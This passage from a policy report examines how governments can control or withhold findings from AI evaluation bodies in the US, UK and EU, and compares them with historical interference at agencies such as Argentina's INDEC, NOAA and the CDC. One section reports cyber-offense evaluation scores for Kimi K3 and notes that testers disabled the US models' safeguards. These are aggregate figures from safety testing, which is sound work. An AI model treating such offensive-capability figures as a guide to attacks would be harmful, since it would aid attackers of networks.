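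Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and only copied in Lutnick, the center's nominal superior. That choice is consistent with the Journal's report of who was making the decisions. The letter, which Budd made public on 30 June, is friendly to the administration. He supports a role for the NSA and asks that the center be allowed to work alongside it. He also reads the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's wording is ambiguous and allows that reading. If he is right, an intelligence agency controls the release of findings as well as the threshold.

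### A report after the halt

On 23 July, six weeks after the reported halt, the center and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot's new model. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to make it freely downloadable within days. The figures below come from NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with the exact percentages taken from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2 is an earlier Chinese model.

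| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, score for turning known software flaws into attacks | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control of the target, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 28.5 steps | 17 steps | 11 steps |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The most capable models had completed it in six or seven. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no active defenders. The testers stated these limits and disclosed that they had switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

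This report is the best evidence against a complete ban on publication. It covered hacking, the subject that most worried the administration, and gave average results for both American and Chinese models. The "pause" may have been narrower than the press understood, or officials may have made an exception for a joint project. They may also have been happy to publish a report in which American models scored well above Chinese ones.

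The last possibility is worth considering because Kratsios was in a public dispute with Moonshot. He accused the company of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder thought the model's weak hacking scores fit the accusation. According to Reuters, Lutnick invited him in about April to co-manage the center, so one of the people helping to run it had a stake in the results of its tests of Kimi K3. Still, Britain's testers put their name to the results, and outsiders can repeat the ExploitBench portion because it is a public test, built at Carnegie Mellon University. Interference is more plausible here in the choice of what to publish than in the scores. To check for it, an outsider would need to know about the assessments of American models that the center finished that summer but did not release.

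The Kimi K3 assessment had no censorship results, unlike the one on Kimi K2. Khanna complained that the center had stopped publishing such findings in its latest reports on Chinese models. Suppression would be an odd explanation, since the administration had asked for this research and would presumably have liked the results. The testers had a week, and the way Moonshot hosted the model meant they could run only some of their tests. They were also working with a British institute that had stopped its work on bias and disinformation, as Fortune reported in 2025. A blanket halt could also explain the gap if it covered findings that nobody in the White House wanted to hide.

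### An acting head and a second line of command

Fall resigned after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the confirmation to 20 July. He may have been forced out, but on this evidence resignation is the safer description. Khanna's letter first says that Fall resigned and later asks why the White House "abruptly ousted" him. The footnote to that question cites three articles that offer little support for an ouster. The Wall Street Journal's appeared six weeks before Fall left, Transformer's still describes him as the center's head, and the third is a WIRED story about Kimi K3. AP later wrote simply that he resigned.

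On 13 August, Khanna wrote to Lutnick asking him to explain, by 1 September, both departures, the deleted web section and the halt. Khanna also asked whether the center would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda. By then Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was also the center's acting head, and AP reported in November that it still had no permanent head. An acting head with another full-time job may have less time, and perhaps less standing, to argue with the White House over a report.

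The center's 2025 renaming came with a new mission, but its second renaming seems to have been only a change of vocabulary required across the government. It followed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST relabelled its general topic page in the same way, and NIST's *Super intelligence* page still describes research, testing and standards.

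The reporting lines matter more. The Information reported on 12 October that three officials were due to move to the White House. On 8 November, AP described an informal arrangement already under way, in a story carried by ABC News. These may be two stages of one change. Both reports suggest that people outside the Commerce Department can now give the center instructions, as the order to stop publishing already implied in June, but neither establishes that the White House has altered a finding. When asked about the center, the White House pointed instead to its new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

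The two figures for the center's budget, $10 million and about $15 million, differ mainly because Transformer includes a federal loan in the higher one. According to Goldman, Congress approved up to $10 million in January 2026, which matches the lower figure. A bill in Congress would raise the center's funding to $20 million and put its role into law.

### The administration's reasons

The administration has not published a reason for the halt. The Journal's sources linked it to a fear that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. That fear would justify withholding attack methods and perhaps more, since a foreign intelligence service could use even a score to identify which model is worth stealing. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a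 secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. She objects that the order does not provide for an unclassified summary to Congress or a review by its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office.

Security is a weaker reason for stopping all public reports. The Kimi K3 assessment gave scores, sample sizes and limits without explaining how to attack anything, so the center evidently knew how to write a safe report on hacking. A finding that a Chinese model repeats party talking points more in one language than in another would not help an attacker.

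The timing also raises doubt about whether the pause is temporary. The officials reportedly asked for it to last while the government put the order into effect. A White House official told Semafor that the testing framework was finished by its deadline of 1 August, yet three months later AP still found no published research. Officials may regard the work as unfinished, and the center had lost its director and other staff, which could have slowed its reports even without a request to pause. But a temporary pause needs an end date or a condition for ending it, and nobody has announced either.

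The other reason, coordination, concerns the reporting lines. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Some evidence supports this. If officials really did learn of Burns's appointment only after it happened, communication was poor. The center's small part in the summer's decisions on export controls also suggests poor coordination.

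Federal agencies already had ways to coordinate on AI testing, however. CAISI's notice about a taskforce set up under Biden lists the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and ten national laboratories among its members, and joint testing among its duties. Lutnick's 2025 mission statement repeated the duty to coordinate and named the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. These arrangements may have worked badly, and moving three people could be a sensible fix. That would not require the center to stop publishing, since its staff had been sharing work with other agencies while issuing public reports.

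## How exposed are the British, European and other bodies?

Most of what happened to the US center required no change in the law, and most similar changes to Britain's AI Security Institute wouldn't either. The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis, but it is part of the Commission, which has its own political interests.

### The UK institute's place in government

British ministers set up the AI Safety Institute without an act of Parliament. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), opens with a foreword by Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary. The institute is legally part of its department, so ministers can change its name, home or task by announcing it.

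At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and made national security and crime prevention its focus, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice from the defence industry's trade body, ADS. The government said that the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute read this as a turn towards military uses of AI in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*.

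The narrower remit is defensible, because a small team can't study everything and Britain has other regulators for discrimination. But bias in a model is a politically awkward subject, and Kyle could drop it without a vote or a published assessment of what the country would lose. A later minister could drop cyberattacks from the remit in the same way.

No statute governs who appoints the institute's head, how long the head serves, or the grounds for removal. The staff are civil servants, whom the government must normally hire on merit through open competition, though the rules allow exceptions for temporary posts. Transformer reported that in September 2025 the institute got an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. By November 2026 it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

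The institute's funding also depends on the government of the day. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that the Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement doesn't give the institute's share, and the Treasury could reduce it later, however large it is.

### One small circle

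Several people have moved between the institute and the prime minister's staff, or worked for both at once. When the Cabinet Office announced Jade Leung's new roles, Narayan credited her with building up the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, which are meant to attract data centres. In her two earlier posts, she therefore helped both to run the tests and to promote the industry. De Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak on AI in Downing Street. Ollie Ilott, an earlier director of the institute, now leads the AI Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

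Matt Clifford, another former prime ministerial adviser on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford has no post at the institute, so the case shows only how closely Anthropic is connected to the people the institute answers to.

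These links help the institute. Transformer suggests that it has more influence across government than the US center does, partly because of its staff's connections. But a tester who also advises the prime minister knows which results would be inconvenient, and may have to defend the policy those results undermine. Nobody has reported that this changed a finding. Giving the two jobs to different people would make such a change less likely, though it would probably also reduce the institute's influence.

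### Who decides what it publishes?

The institute publishes often, but no law gives it the right to do so. The letter of 29 November shows that publication can depend on the prime minister. In the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) posted as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the letter had arrived the day before, read out two passages and said he would make it public. His office says he asked the institute to publish it. If he had wanted to keep it private, the directors would have had no legal right to overrule him.

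Burnham's use of the letter also shows that politicians can have an interest in alarming findings. The directors wrote that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, but that they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham read that qualification to the MPs, but in his press statement he said more firmly that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point." This is ordinary political speech, but the institute is now also drafting technical standards for the international agreement Burnham wants, and he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. A finding that the risks were smaller than he had said might be unwelcome.

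The AI Security Institute keeps some findings internal for a while. In 2025 it found that the hacking skills of open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind those of the best closed models. It reported that figure in 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the subject. There is no sign that a minister held the figure back, and the institute may simply have wanted more data. But defenders could not use the figure to judge how long they had to prepare until the institute chose to publish it.

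### The promised law

Before the institute changed its name, the government promised to give it a legal basis. The government planned a "statutory footing" for the institute and binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In April 2025 eWeek still described a coming AI bill that would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run day to day.

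Ministers then became less definite. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark said that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. Baroness Lloyd, asked in October about binding regulatory functions, stressed the institute's scientific research. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces both exchanges.

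The incidents of 2026 revived the subject but did not produce the bill. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that in September the government declined to support a private bill to ban superintelligent AI but did not rule out narrower measures. The following month Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out measures that would work through an existing cybersecurity bill, including looking at how companies report serious AI incidents and near misses. It does not propose a statute for the institute.

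On 18 November a Commons committee chaired by Byrne listed ten gaps in British AI law, including, second on the list, the lack of any statutory power to access models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. When Burnham set out his plans on 30 November, the only bill his office named was the cybersecurity bill. The institute's promised statute had still not been introduced.

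The statute originally promised was also modest. According to SCL's summary, it aimed to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. It might have stopped a minister from abolishing the institute, but it would not necessarily have made a company hand over a model.

### Dependence on Washington

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House wanted British testers to wait for a US review. Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House wanted to secure US systems first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. That is a plausible reason for a short delay, since a model that finds software flaws may find them in American networks.

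The Trump administration withdrew the request within about three weeks. The Straits Times reported this on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. The same day, Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government. If those included the September models, the institute was testing them after their release, too late to influence it.

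The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said in a written answer of 3 December that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). That may describe its work since October, but he didn't mention the models it missed in September. Ministers could help by reporting such gaps.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has legal powers that the other two bodies lack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the Office. The Office can demand documents, require access to a model through the provider's interface or source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to reduce that risk, or to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.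 A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Office may have no right to the early access that companies give the UK institute voluntarily. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

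The EU's AI Office is better protected from national governments than from the Commission. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and similar rules bind their officials, so a French or Swedish minister cannot give the Office orders. The Commission can, because the Office is part of one of its directorates. The Commission also funds the Office, appoints its head and decides what to publish, and the AI Act does not require it to publish the Office's evaluations. A commissioner negotiating a trade deal with Washington could have a reason to delay an unwelcome finding about an American model.

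### The scientific panel

The Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which acts as a partial check on the Commission. The Commission selects the members for their expertise, and they must be independent of AI providers. Its 2025 call sought 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. Members must publish their interests and may not seek or take instructions from anyone in their work for the panel.

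The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning with reasons, when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It can do the same when it suspects that a model meets the Act's test for "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties, but the Commission has not yet classified it that way. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider.

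An alert lets experts outside the Commission put a subject on its agenda, which outsiders can't do at the UK institute or the US center. It also creates a dated record, so officials who ignored it would find it harder to claim later that they weren't warned. But the Commission may decide not to investigate after an alert, and the Act gives the panel no power to run its own test on an unwilling company. The Commission also chooses the members and decides whether to renew their terms, so an expert who wants a second term has some reason to be careful.

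### Pressure on Brussels

The best-documented pressure on the EU has been about its AI rules. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose its code of practice, which explains how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. In June the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in the Act. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay.

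The Commission refused to pause, published the code and let the duties for general-purpose models begin on schedule that August. In November 2025 it proposed postponing a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Critics saw this as giving in, while the Commission said that companies needed technical standards that were not ready, and both explanations could be true.

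These campaigns show who would have a motive to pressure the Office once it has a finding against a particular company. But lobbying over a law is a normal part of politics, and none of the campaigns concerned a test result. They also took place before the Commission could compel a test.

### Smaller institutes

Five other countries have institutes with a similar purpose, and only South Korea's has a clear place in an AI statute.

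| Country | Home of the institute | Ministry | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Economy, Trade and Industry | No statute of its own |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Science and ICT | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Digital Development and Information | No statute of its own |
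| Canada | The ministry itself | Innovation, Science and Economic Development | No statute of its own |
| India | Partner institutions under the IndiaAI Mission | Electronics and Information Technology | No statute of its own |

South Korean law allows the science minister to operate such an institute but does not require it. In Singapore, a university sits between the testers and the ministry. This may give researchers some of the distance from government that the academics in the LSE survey had, but the centre still relies on government money.

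### The network and the international report

Ten governments, counting the EU as one, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops "safety", as the American and British bodies had already done with theirs. Members compare methods and run joint tests, which makes it harder for one government to choose a convenient method unnoticed. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that such cooperation can survive political trouble in one country. But the network has no treaty basis and cannot require a member to publish anything.

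The International AI Safety Report gives its authors more control. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and the AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it provided the secretariat and that the drafting team drew on expertise from 30 countries, the UN and the EU. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. By contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report from the UN's climate panel line by line. A government that dislikes the AI report can withhold its support but can't change the text. TIME reported that the United States declined to back the February 2026 edition, which was still published.

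That protection covers only the text. The authors review existing evidence and do not test models, so they cannot report a finding that a government has kept secret. Britain also supplies the staff who organise the work, and could withdraw them.

### The three main bodies compared

| | US center | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute for its present duties | No statute; a promised bill has not appeared | Commission decision of 2024 and the AI Act |
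| Who appoints the head | Commerce Department, with White House intervention in 2026 | The government, under civil service rules | The Commission |
| Who controls publication | The administration, which reportedly paused public reports | The institute in routine cases, but ministers can intervene | The Commission, with confidentiality rules |
| Annual budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with a federal loan | Roughly $80–90 million before the 2026 Budget | Part of the Commission's budget |
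| Power to demand access | None | None | Yes, for models on the EU market, backed by fines |

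## How have governments altered or withheld scientific findings before?

Nobody has yet shown that a government altered an AI evaluation body's finding, but these bodies are only a few years old. Scholars and official investigators have documented interference with older agencies: Argentina's statistics institute, the American weather and public health agencies, and Canada's government laboratories.

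### Argentina's price index

In 2006 Argentina's inflation rate passed 12%, despite subsidies and price controls, according to the consumer price index of the national statistics institute, INDEC. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) reports that officials first tried to identify the shops that INDEC sampled. The government could then have pressured those shops to hold down their prices. Instead, in January 2007, it took direct control of INDEC and fired the people responsible for the index. GlobalCapital's *Argentina* reports that Graciela Bevacqua, who had run the index, says she lost her job for refusing orders to manipulate the data.

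Official inflation stayed below 10% that year, while surveys found people expecting 30%. Private economists began tracking small baskets of goods and got much higher figures than INDEC's. The government replied that their samples were too small, which was true of some.

Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, answered it with a much larger sample. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software visited the website of Argentina's largest supermarket every day and recorded the price of each product. He averaged the price changes within each category, such as milk, and combined the categories using the official weights, so different weights couldn't explain a gap between his index and INDEC's. Because his data came from a supermarket, he compared his index only with the official figures for food, drink and household goods. His index showed average inflation of 20.14% a year, while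 INDEC's showed 8.38%.

Online prices might have been a poor guide to inflation, so Cavallo also tested the method on four countries whose figures he had less reason to doubt.

| Country | Online inflation, yearly average | Official inflation, yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

Brazil and Colombia matched well too. In Argentina, the gap remained when he used a second supermarket, counted only goods under price controls, or copied INDEC's basket of basic foods.

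Argentina's online and official inflation rates rose and fell together from month to month, more closely than in any of the other countries. If the supermarket had been unrepresentative, the two rates probably wouldn't have moved together so closely. The official series looked like the real one multiplied by about a third. Cavallo suspected that somebody was changing the totals at the end of the calculation. Only a handful of people saw those totals, while altering thousands of individual prices would have involved many more staff. He couldn't prove this, and the exact method remained unknown.

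In February 2011 the government, citing a law against misleading advertising, sent several economists letters that imposed large fines and threatened jail if they kept publishing their own inflation estimates. Most of the economists stopped, and seven provinces announced that they would no longer publish inflation figures. The government could not stop Cavallo in the same way, because he worked at MIT in the United States and collected prices remotely.

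Argentina's official inflation figures stayed false until 2015, even though the manipulation had been exposed and Cavallo had put daily inflation figures online in March 2008. The official figures don't seem to have fooled many Argentines, who proved good at seeing through them in research described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Citizens not fooled by inflation statistics*. But the false index also distorted statistics that few people could correct for themselves, such as the poverty rate. Using online prices, Cavallo estimated that 6.7% of the population was in extreme poverty in early 2011, compared with an official 2.5%. Argentina declared a "National Statistical Emergency" in 2016, after what Daniel and Lanata Briones (2019), in *Battles over numbers*, call an unprecedented crisis of confidence in its statistics.

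### The hurricane statement

The US National Weather Service is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which, like the US center, belongs to the Commerce Department. On 1 September 2019, with Hurricane Dorian approaching, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit harder than expected. The Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, correctly tweeted that the state would see no impacts. Its forecasters were answering worried residents, and investigators found no evidence that they knew about the president's tweet. Three days later, Trump showed reporters a forecast map on which somebody had extended the danger zone into Alabama with a marker pen.

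On 5 September Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to ask for "a correction or an explanation or both". According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020), Ross gave the task to his chief of staff, Michael Walsh, who was travelling with him in Europe. Walsh called NOAA's communications director, Julie Roberts, in the middle of the night. Later that day a department lawyer typed a public statement while Roberts and Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, were in the room. The statement criticised the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms" that did not match the forecast probabilities.

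Jacobs and Roberts said they had objected to this sentence and been overruled. Department officials didn't remember any objection. The lawyer had kept no earlier drafts, so the investigators couldn't settle the matter. NOAA released the statement that afternoon, unsigned and without the usual clearance. Nobody had asked the forecasters or the head of the Weather Service for comments.

The criticism was technically defensible. "No impacts" was slightly too strong, because one map gave a small part of Alabama a 5–10% chance of winds of at least 39 miles per hour. But Birmingham's forecasters usually wait for a probability of 30–40% before issuing even a watch, the milder form of alert. Officials had used an accurate number to make a correct forecast look careless. An official who wanted to discredit an AI finding could do the same by attacking one overstated sentence in the report.

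The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found no credible evidence that anyone directly threatened to fire Jacobs, but he told investigators he "definitely felt like our jobs were on the line". He had considered resigning or refusing, but expected the department to put out a harsher statement without him, so he stayed and softened the wording. The investigators thought he had reasonably inferred that his job depended on complying. Had they looked only for explicit threats, they would have missed this pressure.

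The agency's staff resisted openly. The Weather Service's leaders praised the forecasts in a message to all employees, without asking NOAA or the department for approval. The Washington Times (2019) reported that Craig McLean, NOAA's head of research, defended the forecasters in a memo he posted on the agency's website. NOAA's scientific integrity officer received four complaints and hired an outside body, the National Academy of Public Administration, to investigate.

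Its panel found that Jacobs and Roberts had intentionally, knowingly or recklessly broken the agency's scientific integrity policy. It rejected a separate allegation that NOAA's instructions about talking to the media had also broken the policy. In *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, Volz (2020) accepted these findings on NOAA's behalf. He noted that the policy covered only NOAA staff. The panel could therefore judge the two people who had recommended removing the sentence, but not the officials who had insisted on keeping it.

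Jacobs denied any breach, and McLean regretted that nobody had recommended a penalty, according to the American Institute of Physics. Government Executive's *IG* (2020) quotes the inspector general's complaint that the department had "delayed, thwarted and effectively estopped" the release of her report, which the department denied. A Republican and a Democratic senator then told Ross that they expected his staff to cooperate with her, according to KSL's *Watchdog says govt blocking report on Trump-hurricane flap*. The full report eventually came out.

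### The CDC's weekly reports

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, publishes its findings in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. Before 2020, officials outside the agency did not help edit it or see drafts. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reviewed more than 200,000 pages of documents, interviewed 19 senior officials, and described how that changed.

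In May 2020 the CDC published an article by its deputy director, Anne Schuchat, on the government's early response to Covid-19. Some in the administration had wanted the article to conclude that the government had done everything it could, but Schuchat did not draw that conclusion. Two CDC officials said that Alex Azar, the health secretary, then threatened to take over approval of the agency's reports if it would not "get in line". The CDC gave way and began emailing summaries of forthcoming reports to political appointees, including Michael Caputo, the health department's head of public affairs, and his adviser Paul Alexander.

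A longer email list sounds like a minor change, but it gave these officials time to object before publication. Agency staff also broke with normal practice by passing some of them full drafts. The subcommittee counted at least 19 scientific reports that officials tried to alter, rebut or delay, and at least five in which they succeeded. Among them were:

- An article on the early spread of the virus. Alexander called it misleading and asked for a new title and some praise of the administration. The CDC changed the title, which then referred to "Limited Early Spread", but left out the praise.
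- An article on an outbreak at a summer camp in Georgia. Editors removed a reference to schools from the opening sentence after comments from Alexander and the CDC's leaders. Publication slipped by two days, to about 15 minutes after the agency's director, Robert Redfield, had finished testifying to Congress.
- An article showing that prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine, an unproven Covid treatment that Caputo and Alexander promoted, had risen 80-fold in a year. It appeared more than nine weeks late. In an email, Alexander had referred to it as "the article we were shelving".

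In August Alexander demanded that the CDC immediately stop all the reports until he could read and "tweak" them. The CDC ignored him. Christine Casey, an editor, told the subcommittee that a superior instructed her to delete Alexander's email and said the order came from Redfield. She printed a copy first. Redfield denied giving the order, and the superior did not recall passing it on. The editor-in-chief, Charlotte Kent, reportedly threatened to resign publicly if the interference continued.

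A journalist's question seems to have had more effect than these internal objections. On 9 September a Politico reporter asked the health department about Alexander's interference. Two days later the CDC's acting chief of staff had him removed from the email list, and within a week he had left the department.

Democrats controlled the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis when it published its findings about a Republican administration. In *Select Subcommittee Republicans' Findings and Democrats' Failures* (2022), the Republican staff accused Democrats of using the subcommittee "as a hatchet against political adversaries". Democrats chose which documents to release and how to describe them, but the strongest evidence is the officials' own emails, which readers can judge without trusting the subcommittee.

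CDC officials told the subcommittee that the reports had kept their scientific integrity. The documented changes are consistent with that, since they affected titles, wording and publication dates rather than data. But the delay of one article until September meant that doctors could not use it when deciding in July whether to prescribe hydroxychloroquine.

### Canada's media rules

Canada's government mostly restricted what scientists could say about their findings. In November 2007 its environment ministry began requiring communications staff to coordinate every media interview with a scientist, and other departments adopted similar rules. The restrictions also covered some published research. For example, the ministry kept David Tarasick from talking to reporters about work on the ozone layer that he had published in the journal *Nature*.

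The rules worked largely by delaying scientists' replies to reporters. Scientists described approvals that took days and press officers who listened in on interviews. One pointed out that reporters who couldn't wait would call someone outside government who might know less. A ministry never had to forbid anyone to speak, and it could defend each step as ordinary coordination.

The scientists' union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), tried to measure the problem. In June 2013 a polling firm invited 15,398 of its members to take an online survey, and 4,069 replied. PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013) gives the results:

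| Scientists' answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% |
| Knew of cases in which their department had withheld information and left a misleading impression | 48% |
| Had been stopped from answering a question from the public or media in the past five years | 37% |
| Had been asked, often or sometimes, to exclude or alter information for non-scientific reasons | 24% |

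The last figure includes requests from companies, campaigners and other departments. It falls to 19% if we count only requests from managers and political staff. The union put the margin of error at 1.6 percentage points, but that covers only chance variation. About 74% of those invited did not reply, and scientists with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. The union also stood to benefit from a striking result. The survey is good evidence that thousands of scientists felt restricted and that hundreds had received improper requests, but the true percentages could be well below those in the table.

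Global News' *Government scientists feel muzzled according to union survey* quotes a reply in which the government pointed to Canada's lead among the G7 countries in support for research at universities and colleges. This did not answer the scientists' complaint, since a government can fund research generously and still control who talks about it.

Scientists had held rallies across the country, and the federal information commissioner had opened an investigation. The government lost the 2015 election, and a year later PIPSC (2016) announced tentative contracts for more than 18,000 public servants. The contracts would give scientists a right to speak about their research without being official spokespeople. *Federal scientists gain scientific integrity clause in new collective agreement* (Henderson, 2016) reported that the union then planned to support American scientists, who expected a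 fight with the incoming Trump administration.

A contract is harder to withdraw than a ministry's media policy, because neither side can change it alone during its term. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Research (RE)* (2024), the agreement for government researchers, lets employees "express themselves on science and their research" within the public service's ethics code (clause 6.02). But clause 7.04 lets the employer suggest changes to a publication or withhold approval for it. The employer must not withhold approval unreasonably and must give written reasons if the author asks. A researcher may therefore be free to discuss a study that the government won't let them publish.

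### What an outsider can check

Cavallo could expose INDEC's false figures without leaked emails or the agency's cooperation because shop prices are public. The hurricane forecast was even easier to check, since people in Alabama could see the weather for themselves. The CDC's interference was harder to detect because outside readers could not tell that an article was late or had a new title. It took emails and interviews to find out. In Canada, anyone could read the published papers, but if someone had asked for changes to a document before publication, outsiders had no earlier version to compare it with.

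AI findings vary in the same way, depending on the model and the test.

| Finding | What an outsider needs to repeat the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How an open-weight model scores on a public test | The model's files and enough computing power | GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench |
| How a closed model behaves as customers receive it | A paid account, while that version is still on sale | GPT-5's answers to questions about Communist Party talking points |
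| What a closed model attempts with its filters off | The company's consent | GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks |
| What an unreleased or restricted model can do | The company's consent, and sometimes a government's | Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 |
| Whether a model crosses a secret threshold | A security clearance | The hacking threshold under Executive Order 14409 |

Outsiders can most easily check what the US center publishes about foreign competitors, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the leading American models are closed. If officials exaggerated a Chinese model's weaknesses, a university could download the model and show that they were wrong, but it would usually have no way to repeat the test if officials played down what a leading American model could do with its filters off.

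Outsiders can still partly check official findings about a closed model. If they get the version on sale to break into a test network, an official report that the model can't do so must be wrong. Failing to break in wouldn't prove the report right, because the filters or the testers' lack of skill might have caused the failure. Outsiders also have to test the model while the company still offers it, whereas Cavallo could compare prices later because his software saved them every day.

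His use of other countries would carry over well to AI evaluation. If outside testers got a different result than an evaluation body did, it would at first look as though they had run the test badly. Their case would be much stronger if their method had already matched the body's results on several models that no politician cared about. To allow that comparison, the body would have to publish its tasks, settings and number of attempts, much as INDEC published its weights.

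Even a good outside check would miss a finding that the body never published. Argentina's government was expected to announce an inflation rate every month, and stopping would have been an obvious admission, so it published a false rate, which Cavallo could test. The US center has no such timetable, so it can go months without reporting on a leading American model, which leaves outsiders with no figure to check.

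## What happened when the scientists were dismissed or the agency was closed?

NIST, the US center's parent agency, has lost a director to political pressure before. In 1953, when it was called the National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Secretary forced out Allen Astin after the bureau's scientists found that a battery additive did nothing. Astin got his job back, but most of the scientists and statisticians whom governments have removed since then did not. In several cases, their agencies kept publishing the same kind of findings after they left.

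### The battery additive

Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, began selling a battery additive called AD-X2 in the late 1940s. Car batteries of the time often failed because hard crystals of lead sulphate built up inside them, and sellers of additives claimed to fix this. Ritchie's powder was mostly magnesium sulphate and sodium sulphate, two common salts. The bureau had tested such mixtures since the early 1920s and had condemned them since 1925, so it saw little reason to treat this one differently.

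Ritchie was better connected than earlier sellers. The historian Martin (2025) writes in *Physics Today* that Ritchie hired an emeritus chemistry professor from Berkeley as a consultant and collected many customer testimonials. In December 1948 a senator asked the bureau to test AD-X2. The director at the time declined, partly because the bureau rarely tested individual products, according to Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*, a history on NIST's website. The pressure still grew, and 29 members of Congress had contacted the bureau about the additive by early 1952 (APS News, *This Month in Physics History*, 2024).

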